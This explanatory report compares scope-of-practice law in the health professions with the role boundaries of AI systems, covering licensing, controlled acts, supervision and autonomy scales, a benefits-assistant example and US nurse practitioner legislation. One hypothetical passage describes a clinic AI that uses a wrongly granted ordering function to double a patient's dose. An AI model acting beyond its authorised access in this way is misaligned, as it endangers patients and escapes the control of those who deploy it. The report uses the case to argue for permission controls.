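# Role boundaries for AI systems and the lessons of scope-of-practice disputes in the health professions

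## What scope of practice means, and what counts as an AI system's role

Scope of practice is the set of tasks that members of a profession may legally perform, and the conditions for performing them. It determines who may diagnose, prescribe, operate or give an anaesthetic, and the health professions have argued over its limits for more than a century. AI systems have begun to do some of the same work. The people who regulate, build or work beside them face a similar problem in deciding which tasks a system should do, under what conditions, and which it should leave to a person.

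Suppose a woman has taken lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, for two years, and her tablets are about to run out. Who may decide whether she should stay on it and issue a new prescription?

A licensed doctor may practice independently in every US state. Whether a nurse practitioner (a nurse with graduate training who examines, diagnoses and prescribes) may do so depends on the state. In *The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence*, Morrell, Shachar and Weiss (2022) sort the states into three groups. The first group, including Massachusetts, gave nurse practitioners full practice authority, meaning that they needed no agreement with a physician. In the second group, Arkansas required a written agreement with a collaborating physician. In the third, Florida also required a written agreement, but the physician supervised the nurse practitioner and delegated the power to prescribe.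 In both of these groups, the agreement sets out which drugs the nurse practitioner may prescribe.

A pharmacist might do it as well. In Great Britain, the first pharmacists able to prescribe from their first day of practice joined the register in 2026, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Royal College of Pharmacy launches national standard and credential*. In Utah, an AI system has been allowed to do it since January 2026. *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*, a note by the law firm Hooper Lundy, describes a pilot in which Doctronic's software renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions, such as high blood pressure, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time.

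### The legal terms

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, defines scope of practice much as above and adds that state statutes and the rules of licensing bodies increasingly determine it. South Carolina's *S.C. Code § 40-42-10* defines scope as "the extent of a licensee's authority to provide health care", including conditions on that authority. A nurse who may prescribe only if a physician reviews a fixed share of her charts therefore has a different scope from one who may prescribe without that condition, even if both write identical prescriptions.

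In the United States, each state legislature sets these provisions in a practice act, a statute that it passes for each profession and can amend. Similarly, the Government of Ontario's *Regulated health professions* lists 27 professions, each with its own legislation.

A licence is one person's permission to practise under such an act. The model bill in *Scope of Practice* (2020), by the Goldwater Institute, a US free-market think tank, defines it as a nontransferable legal authorisation for an individual to perform an occupation exclusively, based on personal qualifications. "Exclusively" means that people without a licence may not do the work, and "nontransferable" means that the holder cannot lend the licence to anyone else, however able. The bill treats certification separately, as a voluntary form of government recognition.

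A licensing board is the public body that admits, supervises and disciplines the members of a profession. According to EBSCO's reference entry *Scope of Practice*, the governor of a US state typically appoints the board, which includes both members of the profession and representatives of the public. The people who enforce a profession's boundary therefore often belong to that profession.

A protected title is a professional name that only licensed people may use, while a reserved act is a specific task that the law allows only named professions to perform. CHCPBC's *Who can do what*, an explainer from a regulator in British Columbia, gives "psychologist" as an example of a protected title and calls reserved acts "restricted activities". An unlicensed person who sells career advice as a psychologist misuses the title but may not be performing a reserved act. Prescribing antibiotics is a reserved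 act, so an unlicensed person who does it crosses the boundary even without claiming a title. Legislatures combine the two restrictions in different ways.

Reserved acts can be defined very broadly. *Federal Options for Maximizing the Value of Advanced Practice Nurses* (Safriet, 2011), written for the US Institute of Medicine, reproduces a Washington State statute under which a person practises medicine by offering to diagnose, advise or prescribe for any human condition, "real or imaginary", or by penetrating human tissue. The legal scholar Barbara Safriet notes that well into the 1970s only physicians could legally pierce ears. Registered nurses once needed a physician's order to take a blood pressure. Other professions gained their scopes task by task, as exceptions to physicians' universal scope, so anyone other than a doctor needs a specific legal provision to renew the lisinopril.

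### Competence, authority and access

Whether the nurse practitioner would renew the prescription well is a separate question from whether she is allowed to renew it. Competence is what someone can do well, authority is what they have permission to do, and access is what they are practically able to do, given the doors, accounts, instruments and payments open to them. Someone can have any one of these without the others.

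Safriet's central example is a nurse with a master's degree and national certification who is licensed in two neighbouring states. In State A she examines, diagnoses, prescribes and admits patients to hospital on her own. In State B, with the same skills, she may carry out a school athlete's physical examination but may not sign the form. Depending on the state's rules, her prescriptions may also need a doctor's co-signature or be limited to a week or two. The two states are composites, but Safriet also describes a real case in which Louisiana's medical board ruled that nurse anaesthetists could not treat chronic pain even when a physician directed them to. Training made no difference to the board, since "expertise cannot, in and of itself, supply authority under law to practice medicine".

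Doctors are in the reverse position. A US medical licence is general, so the same doctor could lawfully practise both psychiatry and retinal surgery, though almost none would. Safriet argues that professional ethics, hospital credentialing and insurers' requirements hold them back, not the licensing statute. *Changes in Healthcare Professions' Scope of Practice*, a guide for legislators from the Federation of State Boards of Physical Therapy (FSBPT) and five other regulatory bodies, also accepts that no physician has the skill to perform every part of medicine. Safriet helped develop the guide, so its support is not quite independent, but the federation of state medical boards put its name to it too.

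Safriet advocates for nurses. The AMA, on the other side, objects that patients come to harm when nurse practitioners and others perform services beyond their education and clinical training, which is a claim about competence. Both sides can accept that being able to do something differs from being legally allowed to do it. They disagree about how much these nurses are able to do, and about how far the law should rely on a given kind of training as proof of that ability.

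Access gets less attention in the professional literature, perhaps because for a human clinician it usually follows from the other two. But a state may let a nurse practitioner admit patients while a hospital's bylaws keep her off its medical staff. Safriet reports that some private insurers would not pay a pharmacy unless the supervising physician's name appeared on the nurse's prescription. In both cases, the nurse has authority she can't fully use. A competent AI system can also lack access. Drug Topics (2026), a pharmacy trade magazine, carried the objection that Doctronic's system cannot measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, while a pharmacist can. A system might apply the guideline perfectly to any reading it receives but have no way to get one.

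With AI, the troublesome case is a system that has access to functions it has no authority to use. Suppose a clinic connects an AI system to its patient records so that it can draft reminder letters. The technician who sets up the account copies the settings from a nurse's account, which can place medication orders. A patient writes in that her blood pressure has been high, and the system finds the ordering function and doubles her dose. The new dose may be correct, but nobody gave the system permission to order anything, and only the account's settings could have stopped it. A temporary clerk with the same login would probably have known that ordering medication wasn't part of the job.

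### What an AI system's role consists of

How far an AI system can overstep its role depends on what kind of system it is. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it produce new text. On its own, it only returns output. An assistant is a language model that a company has trained further and packaged to converse and follow instructions. It can explain what lisinopril does or suggest questions for the doctor, and the user decides what to do next.

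An AI agent can take actions through software tools as well as produce text, and it can carry out a task in several steps without a person prompting each one. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), an Associated Press article, describes one example, Doctronic's prescription renewal system. The chatbot asks about the patient's prescriptions and medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It then either sends the renewal to a local pharmacy or transfers the patient to a doctor. This transfer is an example of escalation, which means handing a case to a person because it falls outside the system's role or the system isn't confident enough to handle it.

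Clinicians seem to distinguish AI assistants from AI agents without being prompted. The physicians and nurses interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* separated consulting an AI tool from delegating part of a workflow to one, though the interviewers' briefing had not drawn that distinction. *A Ratio Cannot See a Machine*, an article on nurse staffing, draws the same line between earlier health technologies, which needed a person to operate them, and agents, which are built to act without one. It also says that most clinical AI in use is still narrow and supervised. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, found that inconsistent terminology obscures what such systems can do, so it is safer to ask which tools a product can use than what its maker calls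 it.

An AI system's role is the set of tasks it may do in a given use. The role boundary is the line between those tasks and the ones it must decline, hand over or leave to a person. The role depends on the use, so knowing which model is involved isn't enough to determine what it may do, much as knowing that someone has a biology degree isn't enough to determine what they may do in a hospital. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), which draws on interviews with organisations that build software, many of them in safety-critical fields, calls a similar idea "scope of agent authority" and reports that it varied within single organisations. One organisation used autonomous agents to modernise old code but kept high-stakes architectural decisions for people.

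The limits of a role come from four places.

The first is law. Perrone reports that US state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals. Doctronic operates because Utah runs a regulatory sandbox, in which the government waives named rules for a limited time so that a company can test a product under supervision. A state can waive only its own rules, as the law professor Sara Gerke points out in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), about a later Utah pilot in which an AI system writes first prescriptions for acne.

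The next set of limits comes from the developer, the company that trains the model. Developers write down how they want a model to behave and train it towards that behaviour, so that it will, for example, discuss the side effects of lisinopril but refuse to help forge a prescription. These limits carry over into products built on the model, but they are learned tendencies, so the model may not always follow them.

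The deployer, the organisation that uses the model in a product or service, adds its own instructions, such as "renew these drugs" or "pass on anyone who reports fainting". These instructions often don't spell out the system's role. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills for Healthcare* (2026) examined "skills", packaged sets of instructions that an agent loads when a task matches their description, and found that most did not explicitly state their boundaries.

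Technical permissions, the last item, are the accounts, data and tools that the system can reach. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) proposes that a separate layer of software control these permissions. The agent may suggest a next step, and the layer determines whether the step is allowed, what evidence it requires and when a clinician must intervene. In this design, autonomy is a permission that someone can revoke, however capable the model is. Such a layer would have blocked the order in the clinic with the copied account, provided someone had left ordering off the list of permitted actions.

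Law and the deployer's instructions mostly determine what an AI system is authorized to do, and technical permissions determine what it can access. Training produces both the model's competence and its inclination to stay within bounds. These four sources can conflict. If a state allows a prescription renewal that the deployer's instructions exclude, the patient only has to wait for a doctor. It is worse when the system's account permits more than the law does, because then no technical barrier stops the system from breaking the law.

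### Why people compare AI systems with health professions

In both cases a new kind of worker takes over tasks from an established one while nobody is sure how safe the change is. Morrell and colleagues make this comparison explicitly, proposing to treat autonomous AI in medicine as a "physician extender", their term for workers such as nurse practitioners who exercise some judgement of their own and extend what doctors can do. They propose this partly because they are dissatisfied with regulating the software purely as a medical device. Device monitoring relies on reports made after the fact, and they cite a US Food and Drug Administration estimate that only 0.5 per cent of device incidents are reported. Patients who use an autonomous product are also badly placed to notice mistakes that a supervising physician might catch.

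The dispute over AI also involves familiar parties and arguments. The AMA, which opposes independent practice by nonphysicians, adopted a policy in June 2026 that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours medical AI, told Perrone that the resistance comes mainly from health workers' economic fears. Safriet made a similar point in 2011 about organised medicine's resistance to nurses. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania who is open to AI prescribing, said that Utah had in effect given "something that is not human a medical license".

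None of this establishes that the lessons apply to AI. Morrell and colleagues explicitly assume, without trying to prove, that independent AI would bring the same gains in access and cost as independent nurse practitioners. The definitions alone give reason for doubt. A licence belongs to one person, who cannot transfer it and whose livelihood depends on keeping it. A model can run in thousands of copies at once, its developer can replace it overnight, and it has no livelihood to lose. The comparison is a hypothesis that may hold for some parts of a role boundary and not for others.

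## How a role boundary is written

Anyone who drafts a role boundary has to tie it to something other people can check. Health legislation ties it to the worker's profession, the worker's title, the task, the patient's condition or the amount of supervision. Each of these controls something different, and most scopes of practice combine several.

### By profession

US states' medical practice acts let physicians practise all of medicine, while every other profession works under an exception. This leaves no gaps, since physicians may perform any new procedure as soon as it is invented. But the exceptions are often worded too generally to settle whether a nurse or pharmacist may do a particular task.

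Lane, Burchim and colleagues (2026), in *Scope of Practice Laws Affecting Team‐Based Heart Disease Care in Rural America*, checked how often US law settles whether a health worker may provide a service. They covered nine kinds of health worker and eight heart-care services, such as prescribing blood-pressure drugs, giving clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack and recording an ECG. They read the laws in force on 1 July 2024 in 11 states and two federal health systems, and coded whether each kind of worker could provide each service. No jurisdiction had defined a scope of practice for community health workers. For the other eight kinds of worker, the law clearly permitted or prohibited the service in only 18 per cent of the combinations.

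That figure makes the law look vaguer than it is, because the researchers coded combinations as "likely yes" or "likely no" when general wording pointed one way. They coded 17 per cent of all combinations as simply unclear, but these cluster around some awkward tasks. For example, it was unclear in 92 per cent of cases whether a registered nurse may carry out tests such as an ECG or a handheld heart ultrasound.

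North Carolina uses two drafting styles. Its definition of a registered nurse's work includes "assessing the patient's physical and mental health", which may or may not cover an ECG. For ambulance crews, the state lists more than a hundred procedures and drugs and marks which of four grades of worker may use each. Across all the jurisdictions, only 3 per cent of the ambulance combinations were unclear. But these lists often did not distinguish emergency from non-emergency care, so a paramedic who visits chronically ill people at home may not know whether the list applies.

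A profession's permissions also vary by place, and pharmacists' vary most. Idaho includes prescribing in a pharmacist's ordinary scope. In Michigan, pharmacists' authority was unclear for all eight services, and in North Carolina seven of the eight were probably outside their scope. A pharmacist who moves from Boise to Charlotte loses most of that authority, even though their skills haven't changed. Nurse practitioners could prescribe in all 13 jurisdictions, but nine required extra training or an agreement with a physician. The researchers coded the statutes by their own reading and chose the jurisdictions because colleagues were already working there, so the percentages may not hold for the whole country.

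### By task

Ontario's *Regulated Health Professions Act, 1991* reverses the default. It lists 14 "controlled acts" that nobody may perform while providing health care unless their profession's own statute authorises them or an authorised professional has delegated the act to them. The list includes cutting below the skin, setting a fracture, giving an injection, prescribing a drug and delivering a baby. CRTO's *Controlled Acts, Public Domain & Authorized Acts*, a guide from the province's regulator of respiratory therapists, describes these acts as posing a significant risk of harm. Taking someone's blood pressure isn't on the list, so anyone may do it.

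The wording of each controlled act matters. The first is telling a patient that a particular disease or disorder is causing their symptoms, when it is foreseeable that the patient will rely on it. Working out the diagnosis and describing the symptoms are not controlled acts. A receptionist can privately suspect that a patient has gout, but telling the patient "it's gout, you can stop worrying" may well break the rule.

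Each profession's statute then authorizes its members to perform some of the acts. Ontario's *Nursing Act, 1991* first describes nursing broadly, as promoting health and assessing, caring for and treating people, and then lists the acts that nurses may perform. The broad description could also fit many other hospital staff, so the boundary depends mostly on the list.

Some exceptions cover ordinary life. A parent may give a child an injection or tell her that she has chickenpox, but may not set her broken arm except in an emergency. Students may also perform controlled acts under supervision while they train.

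A list of controlled acts will miss some dangerous ones, so Ontario added a catch-all. Only a professional acting within their scope may treat or advise someone when serious bodily harm could foreseeably result from the treatment, the advice or an omission from either. Exceptions include delegated acts, counselling and first aid. The catch-all closes the gap, but it brings back the case-by-case judgement that a list is supposed to avoid. Lists also need upkeep. Ontario has amended its 1996 regulation on controlled acts more than two dozen times since 2002, and over half of those changes date from 2020 or later.

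### By title

A title rule controls what people call themselves. In Ontario, chiropractors, optometrists and dentists may use "doctor" with patients, as physicians do. Naturopaths may too, but in writing they must put "naturopathic doctor" after their names. A patient learns from the title that the person belongs to some regulated profession, but very little about what that person may do.

In Ontario, the title rule for psychotherapy took effect before the task rule. A 2007 law created a profession of psychotherapists and made some psychotherapy a controlled act. According to *The Ontario Government Has Proclaimed the Controlled Act of Psychotherapy*, an online explainer, most of the law took effect in April 2015, when the new regulator opened, but the government held back the controlled act until 30 December 2017. For the more than two and a half years in between, anyone could still provide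 psychotherapy.

Some US states now apply rules on the use of professional titles to chatbots. A chatbot that never claims to be a therapist complies with such a rule no matter what else it does.

### By patient or condition

Ontario's controlled act of psychotherapy covers only the treatment of a serious disorder of thought, mood, memory or the like that may seriously impair the patient's judgement or behaviour. A conversation that anyone may have with one patient can therefore be a controlled act with another. A restriction can also depend on the patient's age. Ontario forbids health care that seeks to change the sexual orientation or gender identity of anyone under 18, unless the young person is capable of consenting and consents.

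Other rules depend on what has already happened to the patient. Physician associates train for a shorter time than doctors and work under a doctor's supervision. A government-commissioned review in England recommended that they generally not see undifferentiated patients, whose problem nobody has yet diagnosed or sorted by urgency. Utah limits Doctronic's software to renewing prescriptions for drugs on a set list.

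Somebody has to establish the relevant fact before anyone knows whether a limit of this kind applies. A counsellor often can't tell how serious a disorder is without assessing the patient, which takes some of the skill that the rule assumes she lacks. A drug list is easier to apply because software can check a drug's name against it. But lisinopril can seriously harm a fetus, and the list would allow it for a woman who became pregnant last month unless somebody had thought to add a question about pregnancy.

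### By supervision

Supervision can mean that a senior colleague is in the room, is available by phone, reads the chart next week or signed an agreement last year. A role may also have no supervision. A supervisor in the room can stop a mistake as it happens. One on the phone can do so only if the junior realises something is wrong and calls. A supervisor who reviews charts finds the mistake after the patient has gone home, and a signed agreement helps catch mistakes only if its terms require someone to check for them.

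*Development, implementation, and evaluation of entrustable professional activities (EPAs)*, a paper about radiation technologists in Taiwan, describes a scale with three grades of indirect supervision, in which the supervisor checks every item, the key items, or the key items only if needed. A policy that AI output is "subject to human review" could mean any of these.

Written agreements move the boundary from public law into a private document. Lane and colleagues found that in 12 of the 13 jurisdictions, the scope of physician associates (called physician assistants in the United States) depended on such an agreement. The researchers had to answer "maybe" 85 per cent of the time for physician associates and pharmacists combined. Physician associates' scopes looked unusually consistent from state to state, but mostly because nearly every state left the answer to the agreement. Rural workers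 may struggle to find a physician willing to sign one, and some states also limit how far away that physician can be. The study covers only legal texts, so it can't show how often these requirements have stopped patients from getting care.

### Granting tasks one at a time

A scope written for a profession sets largely the same limits for a surgeon in her first week as for one in her twentieth year. Medical training has an alternative, the entrustable professional activity, which Olle ten Cate, a Dutch professor of medical education, introduced in 2005. It is a unit of professional work that a supervisor can hand over to a trainee once the trainee has shown the competence to do it unsupervised. *Curriculum development for the workplace using Entrustable Professional Activities (EPAs)* (ten Cate, Chen and colleagues, 2015) gives anaesthetic care of an uncomplicated patient as an example.

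Ten Cate and a co-author later added five levels of supervision, which a trainee moves up separately for each task. At the first level she may only watch. At the second she may act with a supervisor in the room, at the third with one quickly available, and at the fourth with only distant oversight. At the fifth she may supervise juniors. She might therefore take histories alone while a supervisor still stands beside her for lumbar punctures.

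*Entrustment as Assessment* (ten Cate, 2016) describes an entrustment decision as one that assesses a person's ability and, on that basis, grants a right to act. Ability alone isn't enough, so a supervisor also looks for integrity, reliability and humility, meaning that the person knows their limits and asks for help.

The name of a task doesn't define it. ten Cate and Taylor (2020), in *The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity*, recommend eight parts:

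- a title
- a specification of what the task includes, with its limitations
- the risks if it goes wrong
- the areas of competence it draws on
- the knowledge, skills, attitudes and experience it requires
- the evidence that supervisors will use
- the level of supervision expected at each stage of training
- the time after which permission lapses if the trainee hasn't practised

The limitations can matter as much as the task. A medical student's version of "taking a history and examining a patient" should exclude high-risk patients who need urgent care, even though the task sounds harmless. The last item usefully adds to ordinary licensing, since a doctor who hasn't done a complex procedure for years may no longer do it safely.

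Deciding how large to make each task is hard. Ten Cate and colleagues reject "care for acute or new patients" as too broad to assess, but they also advise against hundreds of tiny permissions. They recommend not much more than ten major decisions a year about what each trainee may do. Yet the programmes they list range from four tasks for a first year of psychiatry to 76 for three years of family medicine.

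Hospitals can't always grant the final step either. *Barriers to achieving graduated responsibility*, a study of US pathology training, found that residents in almost all programmes could draft diagnoses with minimal oversight. No programme let them sign out a case or a final autopsy report with so little oversight, and many programmes said this work wasn't open to trainees at all.

Researchers have begun to apply the method to AI. *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), which ten Cate co-wrote, proposes judging whether an AI tool deserves trust with a particular task in health professions education. In *Generative Language Models in Medical Education*, Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026) sort the functions a medical school might delegate into levels by how much damage an unreviewed error would do, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. Drafting low-stakes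 teaching material is near the bottom, and the scale excludes unreviewed grading or admissions decisions.

They also point out the limits of comparing an AI system to a trainee. A trainee learns from a supervisor's correction and answers for the result. An AI system does neither, and it may get worse without warning after an update. Their article is an opinion piece and they tested none of the levels, but the objection implies that permission for an AI system has to lapse when the system changes, however often it has practised.

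### Autonomy levels for AI agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by what is left for the user to do. It illustrates all five with the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI, and the agent has the same model and tools at each level. As an operator, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises what she finds. As a collaborator, she divides the work with the agent and can take over its share at any time. As a consultant, she comments on a plan that the agent leads. As an approver, she hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs her to sign off on something consequential. As an observer, she can only read the logs or press an emergency off switch.

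| Level | Medical trainee (ten Cate and colleagues) | AI agent (Feng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watches only | Helps while the user operates |
| 2 | Acts with a supervisor in the room | Shares planning and work with the user |
| 3 | Acts with a supervisor quickly available | Leads, and consults the user |
| 4 | Acts with distant oversight | Asks the user only for approval or when stuck |
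| 5 | Supervises juniors | Decides everything while the user observes |

The two scales look alike, but their levels don't match, since a trainee at level 1 does nothing while an agent at level 1 is already working. A more important difference is who oversees the work. A trainee's supervisor knows the work better than the trainee and isn't the patient. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the request, which can even be another AI agent. A patient who clicks "approve" on a dose suggested by an agent is an approver on their scale, but no hospital would call that supervision. A written role therefore needs to name the approver as well as the level.

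Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Designers can make a very capable agent ask before each step or let an agent with only a calculator run unsupervised. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* takes the compatible view that more authority for an agent isn't better in itself and should match the checks around it. However, the test Feng and colleagues propose doesn't fully separate autonomy from capability. The agent first runs without help, then with approvals, feedback and closer involvement added until it passes. An agent that passes without help gets level 5, even if its designers built it to ask permission, so the test seems to measure how much help the agent needs more than how much freedom it has.

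They acknowledge problems with the approver level (level 4). Users who have stopped paying attention may approve actions without reading them, and an agent may not recognise which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval. If one careless click is all that separates level 4 from level 5, the two levels carry about the same risks.

They also suggest that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would cover one set of tools, prompts and models in one setting, and the developer would have to renew it if any of these changed. A clinician's licence remains valid when the hospital buys new software, but an agent that gains the ability to edit a database can do things that nobody assessed.

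*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, has already adopted the five levels. Their labels can still mislead, because an earlier scale, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents alongside them, names the AI's role instead of the user's. On that scale, "AI as a consultant" means that the system contributes only when a person calls on it, whereas "user as a consultant" means that the agent runs the project and asks the person for advice. Level numbers can mislead too. In medicine, working without supervision is level 5 on the scale in *Assessment of Pediatric Residents in the United States* but level 4 on ten Cate's.

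### A benefits assistant, written out

Suppose a county agency pays a monthly housing allowance and wants an AI assistant to help people renew it. Its staff might write the role like this:

- Task: explain the agency's letters, help with the yearly renewal form and submit the finished form.
- People served: adults who currently receive the allowance and are renewing their own claim.
- Data: the claimant's own case file and any documents the claimant uploads. The assistant may not open anyone else's file or use the payment system.
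- Autonomy level: the assistant drafts the form alone, the claimant approves it before it goes in, and a caseworker approves any change in the amount.
- Escalation: pass the case to a caseworker the same day if payments have stopped, if an appeal deadline is running or if the documents contradict the file.

Approval takes two people because the claimant knows whether the rent on the form is correct and the caseworker knows whether the new amount follows from it.

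The agency could have written a shorter rule, covering only the assistant's title or only its topic. A title-only rule might define the assistant as an "information service" and forbid it from ever presenting itself as a caseworker. A topic-only rule might limit it to the housing allowance and require it to refuse everything else, medical questions in particular.

A man writes that his allowance stopped last month because the agency believes he hid a job. He says he never had the job and wants the assistant to submit a renewal to restart the payments. The agency's letter gives him until Friday to appeal. Because he no longer receives the allowance and his payments have stopped, the full description requires the assistant to submit nothing and pass him to a caseworker that day, with the deadline at the top of the note. The topic-only rule would have let the assistant file the form, since renewing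 the allowance is its topic. The title-only rule would have allowed it too, provided the assistant didn't call itself a caseworker. The man might then have missed the appeal deadline while waiting for an answer to his renewal.

The second request comes from a woman partway through her renewal. The form lets her deduct medical costs, and she asks whether her son's insulin supplies count. She also asks the assistant to copy the amounts from his file at the county clinic. The assistant should answer her question and add up any receipts she uploads, because that is part of helping with the form, but it should not open her son's file.

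Under the topic-only rule, the assistant would have refused to help her at all because she mentioned insulin, and she might have lost the deduction. If the agency had dropped the ban on medical questions to fix this, nothing in the rule would have kept the assistant out of the boy's records. The title-only rule doesn't address either question. If she then asked whether a cheaper insulin would do, the full description would bar the assistant from answering, because choosing a drug has nothing to do with filling in the form.

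Even the full description depends on careful wording. Suppose the escalation rule had read "if the claimant disputes a decision". The man asked for a renewal and never mentioned a dispute or an appeal, so the assistant would have had to judge whether his request amounted to a dispute, much as Ontario's counsellor has to judge how serious a disorder is. If the rule depends on whether payments have stopped, ordinary software can check the case file before the model replies. But the file doesn't record every danger. If a claimant hints that she is afraid to go home, the agency has to rely on the assistant to notice.

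## Who decides when health professions disagree

Even a carefully drafted boundary has no force until a body with legal power adopts it. In the United States, state legislatures pass the practice acts, licensing boards interpret and enforce them, and courts settle disputes about their meaning. Governors can veto a bill, or suspend a rule in an emergency. The professions lobby these bodies and supply most of the members of the licensing boards. Nurse practitioners, who have sought more independence from physicians for decades, have had to deal with all of these bodies.

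### Nurse practitioners since 1965

Loretta Ford, a nurse, and Henry Silver, a paediatrician, started the first nurse practitioner programme at the University of Colorado in 1965. Many poor and rural families couldn't find a doctor for their children, so Ford and Silver taught nurses to examine children and manage common illnesses. These nurses were competent to do this work before most states authorised them to do it. In 1971 Idaho became the first state to let nurses diagnose and treat, but only under rules that its medical and nursing boards wrote together.

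Missouri broadened its nursing law in 1975, and the medical board soon challenged what nurses were doing under it, in a dispute that reached the state's Supreme Court as *Sermchief v. Gonzales* (1983). Two nurses with postgraduate training worked for a non-profit agency that offered family planning, mostly to people on low incomes. They performed breast and pelvic examinations and supplied contraceptive pills and intrauterine devices under written standing orders, which the agency's physicians had signed for each nurse by name. If they found a warning sign listed in the orders, they referred the patient to a physician. Nobody alleged that the nurses had hurt anyone, but the board threatened to take action against them for practising medicine without authority, and against five physicians for helping them, so the nurses and physicians sued.

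The trial judge sided with the board and found that only a medical school graduate could interpret a pelvic examination. The Supreme Court reversed the decision. The legislature had removed the old law's requirement that nurses work under a physician's supervision and direction. The new law also defined nursing by a list of examples that began "including, but not limited to", which the judges read as leaving room for new functions. They noted that the board had never questioned the nurses' training or skill, only their legal right to do the work.

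Both sides had asked the court to define where nursing ends and medicine begins. The judges refused because they expected a general definition to set off "an avalanche" of malpractice suits. They ruled only on what these nurses had done under these orders, so they didn't settle whether a nurse could do the same work without a physician's orders. Courts also have to wait for someone to sue. At least forty states had modernised their nursing laws in the previous fifteen years, yet the judges found no other case that challenged nurses for this kind of work.

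Legislatures have therefore made most of the changes since. The usual classification of state laws is *State Practice Environment* (2026) from the American Association of Nurse Practitioners (AANP), which sorts the states into full, reduced and restricted practice, much like the three groups that Morrell and colleagues described. To count as full practice, a state's law must cover all nurse practitioners. It may still require an agreement for their first few years, since the AANP lowers a state's rating only for agreements or supervision that last a whole career, or for limits on where nurse practitioners may do some of their work.

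*Nurse practitioner scope of practice by state* (Cortigiano, 2026) reports that the AANP counted 27 states and Washington, D.C. as having full practice authority in July 2026. Wisconsin's new law took effect on 1 September, after that count, and Wisconsin would become the 28th state if the AANP reclassifies it. Thousands of nurses received the new credential, according to *Wisconsin Implements APRN Licensure* (WHA, 2026), a notice from the state's hospital association.

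Wisconsin took two attempts to let nurse practitioners work without physician supervision or collaboration. In 2022, Governor Tony Evers vetoed a bill that would have allowed this after 3,840 hours of clinical work in the role, and the AMA and the state medical society supported his veto. In 2025 he signed a compromise law, reached with both nursing and physician groups, that also requires previous experience as a registered nurse. *Wisconsin lets APRNs practice without physicians* (Reynolds, 2026) points out that nurses who no longer need a physician under state law may still need one to bill Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people.

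In spring 2020, New Jersey's governor responded to the pandemic by suspending the requirement that nurse practitioners have an agreement with a physician. In the talk *APRN Legislative Updates*, Livanos (2026), a lobbyist for the national council of nursing boards, says that many people only learned the suspension was still in force when the outgoing governor ended it in January 2026. Nurses who had worked without an agreement for almost six years had 30 days to find a physician willing to sign one. The next governor extended the deadline to 2 April and has signed a law that lets nurse practitioners work independently if they have 5,000 hours of experience and work in primary care or behavioural health. The AANP's definition of full practice covers all nurse practitioners, so New Jersey may still not meet it.

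Missouri has changed less than the 1983 ruling might suggest. In October 2026, nurse-midwives there still needed a physician's supervision, collaboration or sign-off, according to *Missouri's midwife rules are stricter than many* (Taborda, 2026).

### Pressure on the legislatures

States write their own practice acts, but the federal government can pay them to make changes. Its Rural Health Transformation Program will distribute $50 billion over five years, and part of a state's score depends on its rules for nurse practitioners. New Jersey and Tennessee promised full practice authority in return for funding. If they don't adopt it by 31 December 2027, the government can take money back, according to AANP's *RHTP State Resource Sheet*. Livanos says nurses' allies in other states now use the programme to argue against new restrictions, since no legislator wants to lose rural funding.

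The programme scores states by the AANP's map, and the AANP expects future laws to meet its own definition of full practice. One party to the dispute therefore writes the standard that a state must meet to keep federal money. The definition is public and fairly clear, but physicians could reasonably object, just as nurses object to medical boards that rule on nursing.

While Missouri's legislature was considering independent practice for nurses in 2026, the chair of the committee handling those bills, an ally of physicians, introduced one that would define the practice of medicine. It would let other professionals do overlapping work only if a physician stayed actively involved with each patient and held primary responsibility for diagnosis and treatment. Livanos calls this "retaliatory legislation". The bill had not received a hearing by the time of the talk, but it shows how a few words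 in one profession's practice act could undo permissions in several others.

### Sunrise reviews

Legislators hear from both sides and seldom have the training to judge the evidence each side presents. Some states therefore require or request a sunrise review, in which a profession that wants a licence or a wider scope of practice must submit evidence before the legislature considers its bill. The name contrasts with "sunset" laws, which end a rule on a fixed date unless legislators renew it.

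States review these proposals differently. In Washington State, legislative committees ask the health department to assess proposals and make recommendations. Nebraska sends proposals to a technical committee, then the state board of health, then the state's public health director. In Connecticut, a profession must describe its training, the expected effects on safety, access and cost, and any discussions it has had with the other professions affected. Those professions can reply in writing and nominate members to a review committee. Connecticut's legislature ended the career-long agreement for nurse practitioners in 2014, after such a review.

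A review of this sort at least forces both sides to answer the same questions. The guide for legislators from the Federation of State Boards of Physical Therapy and its partners suggests useful ones, such as whether the profession already trains its members for the task and whether its board could discipline them for doing it badly. But the burden of proof falls on whoever wants change, and a profession that defends an old restriction doesn't have to show that the restriction ever protected anyone. The reviewers' findings are also only advisory.

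That advice can have little influence on legislators, as happened in Utah. The state office that periodically reviews licensing rules examined nursing and recommended that nurse practitioners have experience as registered nurses before they qualify. A bill introduced in 2026 set the requirement at 6,000 hours. Legislators cut it to 2,000 and then removed it, but kept the office's proposal to let nurse anaesthetists prescribe. Livanos doesn't explain why legislators accepted one recommendation and dropped the other, but they could have published any better evidence they had.

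### What the two sides argue

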